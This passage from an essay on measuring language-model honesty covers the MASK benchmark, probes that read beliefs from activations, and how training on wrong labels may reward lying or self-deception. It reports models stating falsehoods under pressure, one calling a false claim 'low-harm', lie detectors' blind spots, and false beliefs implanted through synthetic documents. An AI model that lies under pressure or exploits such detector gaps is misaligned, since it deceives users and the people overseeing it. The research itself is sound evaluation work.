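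When new findings arrive, testers can re-grade old answers if they saved the answers and not just the scores. After its audit, FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A smaller test gives less precise scores, and results from before and after a correction are comparable only if somebody re-grades every model.

Re-grading can also introduce a bias, because people mostly check answers that were marked wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions, 100 of them with the wrong label, and a model answers 80% of both the correctly and incorrectly labeled questions correctly. It first scores 74%, from 720 right answers to the correctly labeled questions and 20 mistakes that match a wrong label. If its developer checks every answer marked wrong, the score rises to 82%, above the true 80%, because the check restores 80 right answers but still counts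 the 20 mistakes as right. To avoid this, the developer should also check a random sample of the answers marked right.

If the developer also used the answer key for training, re-grading corrects only the score. A model rewarded in April for saying the conjecture was true keeps whatever it learned until someone retrains it.

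## Honesty tests, which compare what a model says with what it believes

An honesty test compares what a model says with what it believes. A model that calls the unit distance conjecture true because it was trained on a faulty answer key may be perfectly honest. It is dishonest only if it believes something else. Testers' methods for finding out what the model believes rely on a truth standard, even though comparing that belief with the model's statement does not. If they didn't, honesty tests would have a great advantage on contested questions, where testers can't agree on an answer key.

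### How MASK works

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a large test of this kind from 1,500 examples. Each centres on a simple statement whose truth the researchers knew, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". The test has four steps:

1. *Pressure.* The model gets a prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. It might have to write a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass.
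2. *Neutral questions.* In separate conversations without this pressure, the tester asks the model directly about the statement, three times.
3. *Consistency checks.* If the three answers agree, the tester asks two related questions. The model counts as having a belief only if all its answers fit together.
4. *Comparison.* A second language model works out which claim each answer makes, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model lied. If the model avoided the question, the program marks the answer as evasive.

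The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lied. The researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing the model's beliefs with the truth.

To check the procedure, they labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it to drop its role and say whether its answer had been true. Its reply matched the test's verdict in 83.6% of cases.

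Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten in their main table, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of that fall may come from the scoring. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, and a model can be scored as lying only where it has a consistent belief. Suppose a small model has a belief on 50% of the examples and lies on 60% of those, while a large one has a belief on 90% and lies on 40% of those. The small model lies on 30% of all examples and the large one on 36%, so the large model scores as less honest, although it is less likely to contradict a belief it has. In a post also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

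### Newer scores

Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, and some later ones do far better. On the 500 examples that Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard keeps private, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 95% when it reasoned before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's April 2026 summary of results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The trend with scale has also become less clear. *Smarter models lie less* compared honesty scores from a leaderboard with tests of ability and found positive correlations, such as 0.52 with the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models. Most still fitted the old downward trend in honesty, but two of the most accurate were much more honest than it predicted. This split is consistent with Ren and colleagues' earlier suspicion that differences in honesty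 come mainly from design decisions and later training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the model had a lower honesty rate on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt steered it that way, the model was more likely to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it identified that claim as false but called the request "low-harm". Yet Anthropic's automated audit, in which other models probe for bad behaviour in long conversations, found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than its predecessors. The two measures can differ partly because MASK builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and doesn't check for it in the answer.

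A high score doesn't mean that a model usually tells the truth under pressure. Scale AI reports that between about 25% and 35% of responses are evasive or come from models without a clear belief, all of which raise the honesty score. If a model scores 96% and 30% of its responses are of this kind, it stated its belief plainly in only 66% of cases. No model that Ren and colleagues plotted did so in more than 46% of cases.

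MASK also misses some lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often lie about something other than the statement under test. When another model read whole conversations, it frequently found lies in answers that MASK had labelled honest. These misses matter more when deciding whether a particular answer was a lie than when comparing models. Honesty under MASK's kind of pressure also may not predict behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their success as impostors in a deception game and found no statistically significant relationship.

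### Where the truth standard returns

Comparing a model's statement with its belief doesn't require knowing the truth, but choosing the statements for MASK did, because the benchmark includes only verifiable facts and leaves out subjective and widely debated claims. Its scores therefore provide no direct evidence about how honest a model is on debated topics such as the minimum wage.

In about a quarter of the examples, the model's instructions contain the relevant facts, and the tester assumes the model believes them instead of asking what it believes. This assumption is sensible when the facts come from a company's private memo about a product defect. On a contested question, though, a model might read a study and reasonably doubt it. The tester would then be comparing the model's statement with a document the tester trusts, which tests truthfulness rather than honesty.

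A more general problem is that a model's answer to a neutral question is also a statement shaped by training. If developers rewarded the model for repeating the expert consensus, it will probably give the consensus answer to the neutral question too. If it then gives the same answer under pressure, it gets full marks for honesty, even if its other behaviour suggests it believes something else.

Ren and colleagues partly anticipate this by requiring the belief to show up in related answers. In their example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. For a contested claim, the related questions need to be ones that the consensus labels didn't cover. If a model says a food additive is harmless, evaluators could ask it to forecast the results of an unfinished trial of the additive. If it predicts harm, it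 probably didn't believe its first answer.

### What a belief looks like on a contested question

Suppose a model's credence that a higher minimum wage reduces employment is 0.55. A yes-or-no question can't capture this, and the result depends on how the model turns a credence into an answer. If it answers "yes" with probability 0.55 each time, its three answers will agree with probability

$$0.55^3+0.45^3\approx0.26.$$

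Suppose a model thinks "yes" is 55% likely to be the right answer to a question, and a tester asks it the question three times to find out what it believes. If the model says "yes" 55% of the time, its answers will differ in about three tests out of four. The tester will then conclude that it has no belief, so nothing it later says under pressure can count as a lie. When the answers do agree, they will be "no" about 35% of the time, so the tester could record the opposite of the view the model leans towards. If the model instead always gives the answer it thinks more likely, it will say "yes" all three times, and the tester will record the same belief as for a model that is certain.

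The best answer also earns no credit for honesty, because Ren and colleagues have the judging model treat noncommittal phrases such as "some people say" as taking no position. That is right for questions about the poverty rate, where such phrases are usually evasive, but a cautious answer about the minimum wage may express exactly what the model believes.

A better test would ask for a probability several times, in several wordings, without pressure. Let $c$ be the average reply, and let $q$ be the probability that the model's statement conveys to a listener. The gap between them can be scored as

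$$(q-c)^2.$$

This is the part of the expected Brier penalty that comes from misreporting. An honesty score should leave out the other part, $c(1-c)$, because it comes from the model's own uncertainty.

With a credence of 0.3, an honest answer would be "Probably not, though I'd give it about a 30% chance." Without a number, "I doubt it, but it could well be true" may convey much the same, which the tester can check by asking readers what probability they take from it. The table gives the penalties for some other answers, with guesses at what listeners would hear:

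| Statement | Probability conveyed | Penalty at a credence of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| "About a 30% chance" | 0.30 | 0 |
| "It could go either way" | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| "No, it doesn't" | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| "Yes, it does" | 0.95 | 0.4225 |

A flat "no" correctly implies that the model's credence is below one half, but on these figures it misrepresents that credence more than saying the odds are even would. A yes-or-no test would still mark the flat "no" as honest.

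If a model's replies vary with the wording of a question, averaging them can produce a credence that the model doesn't have. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 when asked whether a minimum wage "destroys jobs" and 0.4 when asked whether it "reduces employment". The tester should first check whether the questions mean different things, since employment can also fall because employers hire fewer people. If they mean the same thing, a range of 0.2 to 0.4 is more accurate than a single credence of 0.3. The honest statement is then "I lean towards no, but not firmly", and the tester shouldn't call a report of 0.25 or 0.35 dishonest.

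On contested questions, it is also harder to pressure a model to lie without changing what it believes. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim "new evidence suggests X" because these could change the model's belief. When a question is contested, almost any argument in a prompt could reasonably shift the model's credence, so the tester would need to ask for the credence again after the prompt, outside the role, much as Ren and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

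But as shown earlier, a model trained on labellers' verdicts with a proper scoring rule learns to report the probability that a labeller will mark the claim as true. If it also reports this probability to a neutral questioner, $c$ is a forecast of the labels and may differ from the credence the model acts on.

### Reading belief from internal activity

Researchers have therefore tried to bypass what models say. While a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a small program that takes this list, $h$, and calculates a single probability from it, usually as

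$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that true statements get a high $p$ and false ones a low $p$. Somebody has to label those statements, so an ordinary probe depends on a truth standard from the start.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found a way to train a probe without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with "no". It first adjusts the numbers so that the probe can't simply detect which of the two words is present. It then looks for a probe that minimizes

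$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out answering 0.5 every time. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made the model's own answers less accurate.

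The second term makes the method unsuitable for contested questions. A probe that correctly read a credence of 0.55 would give 0.55 and 0.45 for a statement and its negation. These values are consistent, but the term would still penalise them by $0.45^2\approx0.20$. The search therefore favours probes whose outputs are close to 0 or 1, even on unsettled questions.

Features other than truth also fit the formula. For any feature that is either present or absent for each question, let $f$ be 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. A probe that gives $p(x^+)=f$ and $p(x^-)=1-f$ has a total penalty of zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* and showed that probes learn such features in practice. When they added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice to each text, the probes often learned to predict her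 opinion.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had made a related criticism that year in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They reject the argument that predicting text rules out having beliefs, because keeping track of what is true could help a language model predict. But they doubt that existing probes find any such beliefs. Probes trained on labelled statements often did no better than guessing on simple negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". One explanation is that the probes had learned that "Paris" and "capital of France" go together, which is also true in the negated sentence. Contrast-consistent search could meet its own conditions and still give inaccurate answers.

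Later work partly solved the problem with negation. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found one direction in models' internal activity that separates true from false sentences, whether affirmative or negated, and a second direction whose link to truth reverses when a sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two directions. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for treating an internal signal as a belief: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to guide its behavior.

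Researchers can also train probes to detect lying directly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one on answers that a model gave when told to be honest or dishonest. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. Broader test sets now include strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception. Researchers can also change the internal activity that probes read. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three methods of doing this raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on known and provided facts and smaller on statistics.

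None of this provides a credence for claims about the minimum wage. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe comes closer because it can label a statement "neither" instead of true or false. But its "neither" examples were statements about things the researchers had invented, such as fictional towns. A model has no information about an invented town, but it has read hundreds of arguments about the minimum wage. A probe that labeled both "neither" would fail to distinguish missing information from conflicting evidence.

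### Belief or general acceptance

Suppose a developer trains a probe on 10,000 statements that experts agree about, and it is right 99% of the time on new statements of the same sort. The probe may have found what the model believes, or it may have found what the model takes to be generally accepted, which a model trained on human writing is likely to track. The two are almost always the same on these statements, so the developer can't tell from the score which one the probe found. Alice's opinion raises the same problem, with one person in place of the experts.

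Mallen and colleagues' experiments with "quirky" models don't settle this either. The models were trained to make mistakes when "Bob" appeared in the prompt, but probes still recovered the right answers, so the probes found something other than the models' output. However, the right answers were also the generally accepted ones.

To tell whether a probe measures a model's own belief or its estimate of what specialists accept, a tester needs cases where the two differ. For example, the tester could take a model trained before May 2026, which would have read that specialists expected the unit distance conjecture to hold, and give it the disproof without saying how mathematicians received it. If the model follows the proof, its belief should change much more than its estimate of what specialists think, and a probe for belief should move from "true" to "false". If the probe doesn't move, either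 it measures the estimate or the proof didn't convince the model. To find out which, the tester can ask the model to solve problems whose answers depend on the conjecture.

A tester can also change the signal and see how the model's outputs change. If shifting the signal towards "false" changes only the model's descriptions of expert opinion, the signal represents what experts accept. If it changes the model's forecasts and plans, the signal meets Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition and is more likely to be a belief.

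### When training rewards what a model doesn't believe

Take a model in April that has read the new studies of the food additive and gives a probability of 0.4 that it is harmless. The consensus label is "true". Suppose training gives the model 1 point for matching the label and subtracts $\lambda$ points when its statement contradicts its belief. It has three options:

- It says that the additive is probably harmful, and earns 0.
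- It says that the additive is harmless without believing it, and earns $1-\lambda$.
- It comes to believe that the additive is harmless, says so, and earns 1.

Without an honesty penalty, lying and believing the falsehood receive the same reward, and lying may be easier to learn because the rest of the model's knowledge can stay as it is. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, lying is rewarded less than disagreeing with the experts. But believing the falsehood is still rewarded most, however large $\lambda$ is. So when the label is wrong, a stricter honesty rule adds to the pressure on the model to believe the falsehood.

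Evans and colleagues use the term "strategic delusion" for believing a falsehood because the belief is advantageous. They add that a developer could cause it on purpose, and that this would be especially easy if the developer could temporarily change the system's beliefs on demand. They also compare a complex AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other employees know to be false. In such a system, an honesty test of the part that talks to users would find nothing wrong.

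Whether training changes beliefs in this way is partly an empirical question. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues trained models on artificial documents that presented false claims as fact. The models often treated the claims much like real knowledge, using them in related reasoning and defending them when challenged. The training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. This suggests that a false consensus about an obscure additive would be easier to implant than one that conflicts with much of what the model knows. However, rewarding a model's answers is different from training it on documents, and may change only what the model says.

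A fully deluded model passes MASK because its statement matches its belief. The separate accuracy score would reveal the mistake only if the answer key is right. If the same toxicologists wrote the key, the model gets full marks for both honesty and accuracy. A half-deluded model, which calls the additive harmless but still expects trials to find harm, may fail the consistency checks. If it does, MASK counts it as having no belief, which also can't lower its honesty score.

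Developers are more likely to notice this if they keep a copy of the model from before the training and compare the two versions' forecasts of trials and probe readings. If the probability of harmlessness has risen from 0.4 to 0.95 and the new data contained only labels, the labels caused the increase. Some increase may be reasonable, because expert agreement is evidence. But this model had already learned what the toxicologists thought and that most of them hadn't read the new studies.

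The other standards can open the same gap, though usually a smaller one. Suppose that evaluators who missed one of the studies put the probability of harmlessness at 0.6, and that a panel puts it at 0.5 after hearing two AI systems debate. If training uses squared error, the model's best report is the label it expects, and an honest report of 0.4 costs it the square of the difference:

| Standard | Expected label | Cost of honestly reporting 0.4 |
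|---|---|---|
| The facts, known from a later trial | 0.4, as far as the model can tell | 0 |
| Evidence, as the evaluators weigh it | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Expert consensus | 1 | 0.36 |
| Idealized inquiry, estimated by debate | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Of the four standards, only outcomes give a model no reason to say or believe anything other than what its evidence supports, provided the developer uses a proper scoring rule. If right answers earn a point and wrong ones lose none, a model does best by sounding certain under any of the standards. The middle two figures would be larger if the model had understood something its judges couldn't follow, which is the central problem in work on eliciting latent knowledge.

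This drawback of the consensus standard disappears if the developer uses the standard only to grade claims about what experts think, such as "Most toxicologists consider it harmless".
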